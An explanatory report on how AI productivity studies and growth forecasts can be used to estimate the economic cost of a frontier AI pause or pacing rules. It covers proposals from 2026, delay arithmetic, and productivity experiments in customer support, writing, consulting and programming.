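# AI productivity studies and growth forecasts as estimates of what an AI pause would cost

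## What a pause would stop, and what its cost means

A frontier pause would stop the development of AI models more capable than the best existing ones for a stated time, while existing models stay in use. Campaigners and researchers have proposed one since at least 2023, mainly to give safety research and governments time to catch up. Even some supporters accept that it would have an economic cost. Newer models might raise output, cut prices or speed up medical research, and a pause would delay those gains.

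People disagree about how much a pause would cost. Both sides cite employment records, forecasts of economic growth and experiments on workers' productivity, but economists produced most of these to answer other questions. Whether a number can be used to estimate the cost of a pause depends on which activities the pause would stop and on what the number measures or predicts.

### What the proposals would restrict

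Much of the 2026 debate has been about pacing, which means slowing the development of more capable models without halting it. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the text on his blog, thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories worry that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, so that models do the work of building better models. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so the letter on its own would not stop any AI development.

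The think tank IFP called "pacing" vague and proposed a narrower meaning. Under its proposal, regulators would name the kinds of automated research that pose severe risks. Once a company crossed a threshold, regulators would give it incentives to move staff and computing power from that research to safety work or diffusion, the spread of existing AI tools to more people, firms and tasks. Models could still improve much faster than they do today.

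About a week after the letter, the nonprofit AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for American law.

| Option | What companies would have to do | What would keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models, including internal ones, for instance by spending all computing power on outside customers | Existing models, and human work on making them cheaper to run |
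| Compute minimums | Spend perhaps 70 percent of computing power on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish | Existing models, and work on better ones with the remaining 5 percent |
| Age limit | Use AI in AI research only if the model finished training perhaps nine months earlier | Training new models and selling them to customers |
| Risk ceiling | Keep outside assessors' estimate of existential risk under a limit, such as 1 percent a month | Anything that stays under the ceiling, including more capable models |

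Only the temporary pause is a frontier pause, and it is proposed as a stopgap until one of the other rules is ready. The existing AI business would continue during the pause, with more computing power for customers than before. The cost of a pause would therefore be the benefits people would have gained from better models, not the present revenue of AI companies or the value people already get from chatbots.

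In September, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued for slowing AI development. Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He proposed placing outside evaluators in each AI company, setting common limits for companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Training would continue under his proposal. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability.

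In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He wants legislation instead. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the two options he suggested: capping the computing power used for AI research, or blocking new models that lack matching safeguards. Amodei prefers blocking models. He also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help improve its successors.

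BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days and put off pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026) noted in *AI* that safety and security staff may use a new model during the wait.

Some pacing plans have no fixed length. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text before its later training. Kaplan (2026) explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone. The length of the delay would depend on how fast safety research went.

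*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a far stricter plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers warn that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Under its draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress until it is safe to resume, potentially for decades. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in use in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover new models trained on that scale. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms and require owners of more than 16 top-end AI chips (or the equivalent) to keep them in monitored facilities. Existing models would stay in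 use, and narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up beneficial AI capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

People use "slowing AI" to mean both a two-week wait and a halt of several decades, so a cost estimate for one is no guide to the cost of the other.

### GDP, productivity and consumer surplus

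Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the finished goods and services a country produces in a year. Economists adjust it for inflation when they compare years, so 2 percent growth means 2 percent more goods and services rather than higher prices.

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. If a translation agency translates 1,000 pages in 500 hours, its labor productivity is two pages an hour. If new software lets the same staff finish in 400 hours, labor productivity rises to 2.5 pages an hour. GDP does not rise, because the agency still produces 1,000 pages, unless the agency or somebody else uses the 100 saved hours to produce something more.

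Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all inputs, labor and capital together, where capital means things like buildings, equipment and software. In the standard method economists take the growth of output, subtract the part that more capital and more hours can explain, and count the remainder as TFP growth:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labor's share of income × growth in hours)

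If capital earns a third of national income, hours are flat, and firms install 3 percent more equipment, output and labor productivity both rise by about 1 percent, while TFP does not change. The distinction matters for AI because data centers are expensive. If a pause prevents a gain that would have come from more equipment, the country saves what it would have spent on that equipment. A lost TFP gain brings no such saving, because TFP growth is extra output from the same workers and machines.

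None of these measures includes everything people get from AI. Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. Someone who would pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot and pays $20 has a surplus of $30, and only the $20 appears in GDP. If the chatbot is free, the surplus is the whole $50 and almost none of it appears in GDP. GDP leaves out even more of the value of better health. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. GDP would include sales of the new medicines and the survivors' work, but not the value to the survivors of being alive. Economists call the broader quantity, how well off people are, welfare, and consumer surplus is one part of it.

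### Levels, growth rates and ten-year totals

The level of GDP is how much an economy produces in a year, and the growth rate is how fast that amount rises each year. A gain of "1 percent" can refer to either. In an economy that grows by 2 percent a year, a technology that raises the level once, by 1 percent, leaves output 1 percent higher in every later year than it would have been. A technology that raises the growth rate by 1 percentage point, from 2 to 3 percent, leaves output about 10 percent higher after ten years (1.03¹⁰ ÷ 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.10) and about 22 percent higher after twenty.

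Forecasters often give a ten-year total, such as "AI will raise GDP by 10 percent over ten years." This usually means that output in the tenth year will be 10 percent higher than it would have been without AI. If the gain builds up evenly, each year of progress adds about 1 percent. A two-year pause would then mean a loss of about 2 percent of GDP, and only if the whole gain depends on newer models. An opponent of the pause who mistakes the 10 percent for a yearly gain would put the loss at 20 percent, which is ten times too high.

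The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If a forecaster expects AI to add 1 percentage point to growth every year, and a supporter of the pause reads this as the total for the decade, the same two-year delay will seem to cost 0.2 percent.

"Cumulative" can also mean the extra output of all ten years added together. If the gain rises by one percentage point a year, from 1 percent of GDP in the first year to 10 percent in the tenth, the total is 55 percent of one year's GDP. The same forecast can therefore be reported as 1 percent (the yearly increase), 10 percent (the gain in the tenth year) or 55 percent (the ten-year total).

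### The loss from a delay

The forgone benefit of a pause is the difference between what people would have without the pause and what they would have with it, so estimating it requires a forecast of both futures. Even if output grows every year during a pause, the pause can still be expensive if output would have grown faster without it. The forgone benefit doesn't include any harm the pause would prevent, which must be estimated separately.

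A simple formula gives the size of the gap. Say that AI adds b percent to GDP each year, so that after t years output is b × t percent higher. A fraction s of this gain, the frontier share, depends on models more capable than today's. The rest comes from diffusion. Without a pause, the gain after t years is

(1 − s) × b × t + s × b × t

A pause of d years does not interrupt diffusion, but the part that depends on newer models now starts d years late. Once the pause is over, the gain after t years is

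(1 − s) × b × t + s × b × (t − d)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves s × b × d, which does not depend on the number of years t. Output therefore stays about s × b × d percent lower for as long as newer models arrive d years late.

Suppose AI adds 1 percent of GDP a year, half of that gain depends on newer models (s = 0.5), and the pause lasts two years. The loss is 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1 percent of GDP. In an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the United States', that is $300 billion a year. These values only illustrate the arithmetic, and the real value of s is much harder to establish.

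How long the loss lasts matters as much as its size. In the table below, the gap either stays open or closes evenly over the four years after the pause.

| Year from the start of the pause | Loss with a permanent lag (% of GDP) | Loss with catching up (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 6 to 10 | 1.0 each year | 0 |
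| Ten-year sum | 9.5 | 3.0 |

With GDP held at $30 trillion, the same pause costs $2.85 trillion over ten years in one case and $900 billion in the other. With a permanent lag, the losses also continue after the tenth year.

Which case is closer to the truth depends partly on how the pause is designed. Under the AI Futures Project's temporary pause, human engineers would keep making models cheaper to run, and companies might generate training data to use later. Developers could then move faster than usual once the pause ended. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would restrict the research itself, so developers would have less to help them catch up. Scher and colleagues also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. American customers might then get newer models from abroad, which would make the economic lag shorter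 than the pause.

The loss from a delay can also shrink without anyone speeding up development. The formula assumes that the gain from newer models grows in a straight line. More generally, if the gain follows a path F(t), a delay of d changes it to F(t − d), and the loss in year t is F(t) − F(t − d). This loss grows every year if progress accelerates, but it shrinks toward zero if newer models eventually run out of work to improve and F flattens.

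Under the milder proposals, the delay d can be longer or shorter than the wait the rule specifies. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) uses the project's modeling to study other milestones. He finds that a wait of 60 to 90 days, which he assumes would apply to every small improvement in a model, delays the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining, which leaves its other research running, delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days in the modeling, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

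With the round numbers above, a lag of 126 days would cost about 0.17 percent of GDP, and a lag of two or three days about 0.003 percent. Both analyses rest on the same group's modeling, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right. The milestones are also well beyond today's models, and the delay to next year's ordinary office software could be quite different.

The formula also holds diffusion constant. A rule that sends all computing power to customers might speed diffusion up and recover part of the loss, while a pause that discouraged investors from building data centers would slow diffusion and add to the loss. Firms also need time to adopt a new model, so some of the loss would appear only after the pause ended. Simple multiplication is accurate only for small numbers. If newer models added 10 percent a year, two lost years would leave output about 17 percent lower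 (1 − 1 ÷ 1.1²), not 20.

### Four tests for a figure

Economists rarely publish b or s under those names. A figure can serve as an estimate of what a pause would cost only if it passes all four tests below. A figure that fails may still supply part of the formula.

1. It measures output or welfare. Hours saved on a task, the share of workers who use AI and the sales of AI companies are different quantities. A worker who saves an hour may produce more, go home early, or sit waiting for a colleague's approval. Going home early is a gain in welfare but adds nothing to output.

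2. It covers the whole economy. A large gain in one occupation may be a small one nationally, because the occupation accounts for little of what the country produces. One firm's gain can also come out of a competitor's sales.

3. It separates newer models from existing ones. A forecast of everything AI will add includes gains that would arrive during a pause anyway, as more firms adopt the tools already on sale. Anyone who uses the whole forecast as the cost has set s at 1, often without noticing.

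4. It reflects current technology. A pause that began in 2027 would leave people with the models of 2027, and an experiment with a 2023 chatbot reveals little about what those models can do. The error can go in either direction. An old result may understate how much AI adds to output each year, but it may also lead a reader to credit future models with work that existing ones already do.

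## Experiments in customer support, writing and consulting

The best-known evidence that generative AI makes people more productive comes from studies of technical support agents, professional writers and management consultants. They did the work between 2020 and 2023, using models that are now several generations old. Researchers measured the task-level gain, meaning the time AI saves or the quality it adds on one kind of work.

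### Three early studies

In 2020 a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small firms began giving its support agents an AI assistant. The assistant ran on GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released that year. The assistant's developer had trained the model further on past support chats, with extra weight on those of the best agents. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and agents could ignore it. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) covers 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines. About 1,600 of the agents received the assistant.

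The trainers could hold only a limited number of sessions each week, so members of the same team got the assistant at different times. This let the economists use a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change in agents' output after they got the assistant with the change over the same months among agents who did not have it.

Before the tool, agents resolved 1.97 issues an hour. With it they resolved about 0.30 more, a gain of 15 percent. (Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave 14 percent in their 2023 draft, so both figures are cited.) Chats became 8.5 percent shorter, agents handled more of them at once, and customer satisfaction stayed the same. Output rose by 36 percent among the least skilled fifth of agents and not at all among the most skilled fifth, whose chats became slightly worse. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six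 months' experience who didn't.

Some of the benefit came from what agents learned by using the assistant. When the assistant went down, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, though outages were rare and the estimates are noisy.

The design's main weakness is that managers chose which agents got the tool first, and they may have picked their stronger ones. To check this, the economists used the date the tool first reached an agent's team instead of the date the agent got it, and they found a larger gain.

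Random assignment avoids the problem. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals online in January and February 2023, including marketers, grant writers and managers. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email, with bonuses for good work. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second task. Professionals from the same occupations graded the writing without knowing who had used AI.

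People without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average to finish the writing task. Those with access took 11 minutes (40 percent) less, and the quality of their work was 18 percent higher. People who had done badly on the first task improved most. Most users barely edited what ChatGPT wrote, and their grades were no higher than those for raw ChatGPT output, so the gain came almost entirely from the model doing the writing.

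In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 working paper that a journal published in 2026, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested a stronger model with more specialized workers. Their subjects were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, and the model was GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023. About half the consultants worked through 18 tasks in developing a new shoe for a neglected market, from listing ideas to drafting a press release. Those with AI completed 12 percent more of the tasks, worked 25 percent faster and received grades about 32 percent higher. Design students with footwear experience later regraded the shoe ideas for creativity alone and found a smaller gain of 12 to 14 percent, although their grades for the whole set of tasks showed a larger gain.

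The other consultants got a business case that the researchers had refined over several rounds of testing until GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. They had to work out which of a company's brands had the most room to grow. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in the interview notes. Without AI, 84.5 percent of consultants found the right answer, compared with 70.6 percent of those who had AI and 60 percent of those who had AI and a short course on using it. Graders who did not know the right answer rated the AI users' recommendations as more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong, so a client might find such mistakes harder to catch.

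The researchers picked this case because GPT-4 failed at it, so the result does not measure how often consultants face such work. Without knowing that, nobody can subtract the losses from the gains to get a figure for the whole job.

### Newer trials in ordinary workplaces

Papers from 2025 and 2026 cover more of the working week and more kinds of workers. The two largest trials among them still tested tools from 2023 and 2024, because experiments take a long time to run and publish.

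Microsoft organized the broadest of these experiments to test Copilot, which adds a generative AI assistant to the company's email, meeting and document software. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms, half of whom were randomly assigned to receive Copilot. The trial ran for six months at each firm, between September 2023 and October 2024. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but the results are not especially flattering to the product.

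Before the trial, participants spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours. Many people with access rarely used it; for those who used it in at least half the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours. Time in meetings did not change, even though people used Copilot most in meetings. Workers didn't complete more documents, but they finished the ones they wrote with colleagues faster, by about 25 percent among regular users.

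Dillon and colleagues think the reason is coordination. People can change how they handle their own email, but they need everyone's agreement to shorten meetings, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on the trial, found that meeting time fell significantly at as many firms as it rose.

The email figure comes from software logs and includes gaps of up to 15 minutes between two emails. Copilot users bunched their email into fewer sessions, which removes gaps from the total. Part of the saving could therefore come from bunching rather than from faster reading or writing.

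In early 2024 the Chinese retailer Alibaba ran a trial that is easier to compare with the American support study. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed the work of 5,940 agents who handle returns, refunds and similar problems by chat. For four weeks, a random half could use an assistant that used Alibaba's Qwen language models to suggest what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

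Access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1 percent, compared with 8.5 percent at the American company. Agents with access used a suggestion in only about 29 percent of their chats on an average day. Ni and colleagues estimate that using one in every chat would have cut chat time by 4.1 percent. Customers gave slightly higher ratings but came back with the same problem just as often, so the assistant apparently made the service more pleasant without solving more problems. Among the best fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back.

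The small effect is surprising because every agent in the trial had been in the job for less than a year, and newer agents gained the most at the American company. But Alibaba's chats lasted about eight minutes and followed fairly standard procedures, while the American ones took around 40 minutes and often required a technical diagnosis. Alibaba's agents already had a searchable library of standard replies, and customers reached them only after a chatbot had failed to help.

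The table puts the time savings from all five experiments on a common scale. Someone who needs 40 percent less time for a task can do 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 times as much in an hour, which is a 67 percent rise in output per hour. All the figures are averages for everyone who received the tool, including people who did not use it.

| Experiment | AI tool and period | Time on the task | Work done per hour on the task |
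|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, technical support | GPT-3 assistant, 2020–21 | −8.5% | +15% (measured directly) |
| Noy and Zhang, short writing tasks | ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, early 2023 | −40% | +67% |
| *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, shoe project | GPT-4, 2023 | −25% | +33% |
| Dillon and colleagues, email | Copilot, 2023–24 | −11% | +12% |
| Ni and colleagues, retail support | Qwen assistant, early 2024 | −1.1% | +1% |

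The largest gains come from short assignments that researchers wrote for an experiment, and the smaller ones from people doing their usual jobs. The tasks changed along with the models, so the table is not evidence that newer models help less. The last two rows are approximate because Alibaba's agents often handle several chats at once, which makes the length of a chat only a rough guide to the work involved.

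In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues asked 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to spend a day on real product problems, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. They report that people working alone with AI produced proposals as good as those of pairs without it. The experiment covered only one day at the start of a process that also includes testing, manufacturing and selling the product, so it doesn't show that half the staff could do all of a company's product development.

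In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) ran an online experiment outside firms, giving a business problem to 1,174 adults with very different levels of schooling. AI narrowed the productivity gap between more and less educated participants, but a gap remained in a follow-up exercise without AI. The support agents who stayed faster during outages had used their assistant every working day for months, which may explain why they seem to have learned more from AI than these participants did.

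### From a task to a firm or an economy

The percentages in the table don't measure how much a firm's output would rise if its staff had the tool, partly because researchers choose tasks that suit AI. Noy and Zhang acknowledge that their assignments called for clear, generic prose, needed no knowledge of a particular company and did not depend on precise facts. They expected smaller direct gains in the real economy. Of the participants who were not using ChatGPT at work two weeks after the experiment, a third said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products. The economist Anders Humlum, who has studied chatbot use across Danish workplaces, told Fortune (2025) that most earlier research had focused "exactly on the occupations where the time savings are largest". He found much smaller savings in a broader range of jobs.

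Even a large percentage saving on a task frees little time if the task takes up a small part of the week. Suppose a marketer spends four hours of a 40-hour week on the kind of writing Noy and Zhang tested. A 40 percent saving frees 1.6 hours, or 4 percent of the week. If marketers account for a tenth of the firm's costs, the saving is worth 0.4 percent of the firm's total costs. Email takes up far more of an office worker's time, but access to Copilot still saved only 1.3 hours, or about 3 percent of a 40-hour week.

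For time savings to raise output, workers also have to use the freed time productively. Dillon and colleagues found that regular Copilot users gained almost four hours a week in blocks of at least half an hour without email, but the researchers could not see how people used those hours. The workers answered about as many email threads as before and completed no more documents than before, though their output may have improved in ways the logs don't record, such as better decisions. About 50 minutes of the weekly saving came from email outside regular working hours, which improves welfare but not output.

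Support work is limited instead by how many problems customers bring. If agents resolve 15 percent more issues an hour, the company needs about 13 percent fewer agent-hours for the same number of issues (1 − 1 ÷ 1.15). It can cut staff or answer customers sooner. Noy and Zhang raise the same question about demand for whole occupations. They suggest that customers might buy much more programming if it became much cheaper, but doubt that demand for advertising could grow as much.

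A quality gain that helps a business persuade people can be large for one firm and close to zero for the economy, because it may come at competitors' expense. A charity that uses AI to write better grant applications may win money that another charity would have received. Once every applicant uses AI, all the applications are better, but the funder still has the same sum to give away. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) covers field experiments at an online retailer, where extra sales may likewise be purchases that customers would otherwise have made at another shop.

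Time savings do not cancel in this way. When rival software companies all resolve customers' problems with fewer hours of support work, competition may force them to lower their prices. The first company to adopt the tool then loses its advantage, but customers still pay less and the saved labor can go to other work.

The eventual gain could also be larger than the experiments suggest. The researchers mostly added an AI tool to a job that otherwise stayed the same. Dillon and colleagues expect bigger changes once firms reorganize work around AI, which they note took time with earlier technologies. The headline measure also leaves out some benefits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that fewer agents quit after the assistant arrived. They cite industry estimates that 60 percent of contact center agents leave each year, at a cost of $10,000 to $20,000 each in the United States, so better retention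 could be worth a lot to an employer even if nobody worked faster.

### What a pause would keep

Existing models would stay in use during a frontier pause, including many far more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023. Most of the gains in these experiments would therefore remain, and could keep growing as more people adopt AI. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), a study of more than twenty companies, reports that about half of American workers said they used AI in January 2026.

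Introducing people to an existing AI model can be enough to increase its use at work. Two months after Noy and Zhang's experiment, 42 percent of the participants who had been given access to ChatGPT had used it at work in the previous week, compared with 27 percent of the others.

Opponents of a pause who quote the 15 percent from customer support or the 40 percent from writing as its cost are therefore counting benefits that people would still have. The same results are better used to show what a pause could delay, since every one of these gains once depended on a model that did not exist yet. If developers had stopped in 2019, before GPT-3, support agents would have gone without their 15 percent for as long as the pause lasted. This suggests that a pause beginning in 2027 would be no less costly.

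Two findings support this reply. In the writing experiment, people mostly handed in what the model wrote, so a better model would have directly improved their work. In the consulting experiment, AI users did worse on the brand case than consultants without AI because GPT-4 could not solve it. With a model that could solve it, they might have done better.

The reply is right that new models can bring new gains, but these experiments cannot show how large the next gain would be. They compare people who have AI with people who do not, whereas a pause would delay the step from a good model to a better one. The gain from that step could be smaller or larger than the first. ChatGPT cut a 27-minute writing task to 16 minutes, so a later model could save more than the 11 minutes ChatGPT saved. But some of the remaining time goes to reading the assignment and checking the result, which a better model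 may not shorten much. Only experiments that give different people different models can measure the gain from a better model directly. The support study provides weak evidence of this kind. Agents who joined later started with a more recently updated version of the assistant, and their first-month gains were about the same as those of earlier agents. But those updates came within months of each other and did not involve a new generation of models.

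Suppose support makes up 5 percent of a software firm's costs. Using 13 percent fewer agent-hours would save about 0.65 percent of total costs. If the next generation of models would save the same amount again, a two-year pause would cost the firm about 0.65 percent of its total costs each year. If it would save a tenth as much, the loss would be about 0.065 percent a year.

The firm would also have to be ready to use the new model. In the Copilot trial, workers with access to the same tool used it in 6 percent of weeks at one firm and 75 percent at another. Where people worked was a better predictor of their use than their earlier work habits. At Alibaba, 18 percent of the agents with access never used a suggestion. Where training, management or habit is the obstacle, a firm loses little at first if better models are delayed. These trials covered early months with unfamiliar tools, though,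 and a firm that has since reorganized its work around AI would have more to lose from a pause.

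## Experiments and records from programming

Programmers took up generative AI early and their work leaves detailed records, so researchers have followed them through several generations of tools. In 2022, AI could suggest the next few lines of code. By spring 2026, when the latest records end, programmers were handing whole tasks to agents, AI systems that edit files, run code and correct errors with little supervision. These studies come closer than the trials with customer support workers and consultants to measuring what newer models add. They also show a large gap between how much code programmers produce with AI and how much software reaches users.

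### Trials of an autocomplete tool

GitHub Copilot, which is separate from Microsoft's office assistant of a similar name, began as a tool that suggested code while a programmer typed. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested it in May and June 2022 on 95 freelancers, most of them from India and Pakistan. Each was asked to write a simple web server, with higher pay for finishing faster. A randomly chosen group had Copilot. Among the 70 who finished, people with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a saving of 56 percent. Because the trial was small, the true saving could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 89 percent.

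The task was a self-contained exercise. Participants were done when their program passed twelve automatic tests, which they could see in advance, and nobody checked the quality of the code beyond that. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or for GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analyzed trials among 4,867 programmers doing their normal jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and an anonymous electronics manufacturer in 2022 and 2023. Each company gave Copilot to a random part of its staff first. The main outcome was the number of pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to check. People who used Copilot completed 26 percent more pull requests a week.

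That average is imprecise, with a plausible range of roughly 6 to 46 percent. The estimates for the individual companies were 27 percent for Microsoft and 18 and 54 percent for the other two, and only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero. Accenture had also abandoned an earlier trial after layoffs hit 42 percent of the participants. That trial's estimate was a 39 percent fall in pull requests, with a very wide margin of error, and including it lowers the average gain to 21 percent.

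Only 8.5 percent of the people Microsoft offered the tool to signed up in the first two weeks, and the share passed 40 percent only after reminder emails five months later. By April 2023, programmers in the comparison group were asking for AI too, so the company ended the trial early.

### METR's trials

METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, studied a harder setting in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers with an average of five years' experience on their large open-source projects, whose code is public. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and a virtual coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because they defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not inflate the results by splitting AI-assisted work into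 more tasks. When they could use AI, most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the Claude models of early 2025.

Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a plausible range of 2 to 39 percent. The programmers had expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted savings of almost 40 percent. The freelancers in the Copilot trial instead underestimated the benefit, guessing that the tool raised productivity by 35 percent when the measured effect was much larger. Programmers' own estimates of AI's effect are therefore poor evidence, since they can be too high or too low.

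Screen recordings suggest that people using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. They knew their projects so well that AI could give them little new information, and it lacked their unwritten knowledge.

When AI was allowed, programmers submitted 47 percent more lines of code for tasks of the same expected length, but they took 19 percent longer to finish. A manager who measured lines per hour would therefore have recorded a productivity gain of about 24 percent (1.47 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 1.24).

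Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for smaller projects, unfamiliar code or later models. In August 2025 METR began a second trial, using newer tools, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the original ten now took 18 percent less time with AI and the newcomers took 4 percent less. Both results are consistent with no effect. The plausible range for the original ten runs from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more.

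METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, because they did not want to risk having to do them without it. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. People who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long any single task took.

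For these reasons METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger than the measured one. It is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop people from holding back tasks that suit AI, but they would be artificial, as the web server exercise was.

Surveys are easier to run than trials, but they rely on people's own estimates, and the programmers in the first trial misjudged how much AI affected their speed. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong those programmers had been.

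### Pull requests at one company

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 programmers there between January 2024 and April 2026. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The average programmer submitted 21 pull requests a month before the order and 44 by April 2026.

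He and colleagues used the difference-in-differences method, as in the customer support study, to isolate the effect of AI, and found that it raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026 and could reflect better models or something unrelated to AI, so the full effect is between about 1.5 and 2.1 times. Heavy users gained the most, while light users gained nothing. The gain was 44 percent in code collections started since 2022, but only 12 percent, and not statistically significant, in older ones. METR's first trial, which found a slowdown, took place on old and large projects.

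The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so people were not splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a target. The additional pull requests contained new features and bug fixes more often than routine upkeep. However, He and colleagues could not measure what the added code was worth to customers.

Review became the constraint because the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. AI reviewers made up for the decline in human review, and the share they covered rose from 19 to 84 percent.

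The share of changes that programmers had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. That figure would not capture slower damage, such as code that nobody on the staff understands. Elsewhere the decline in review may be milder. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects at 224 organizations and found that people reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8 points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor removed the difference.

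### From written code to used software

A completed pull request doesn't benefit customers until somebody has tested and released the software and customers have started using it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers through the stages of production on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly one year earlier, because people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

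The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and one pull request may contain several commits.

| Stage | Autocomplete (adopted 2022) | Agents supervised by the programmer (adopted 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
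| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Newer agents can also work unsupervised. Commits rose by about 180 percent and releases by about 30 percent with all three kinds of tool combined.
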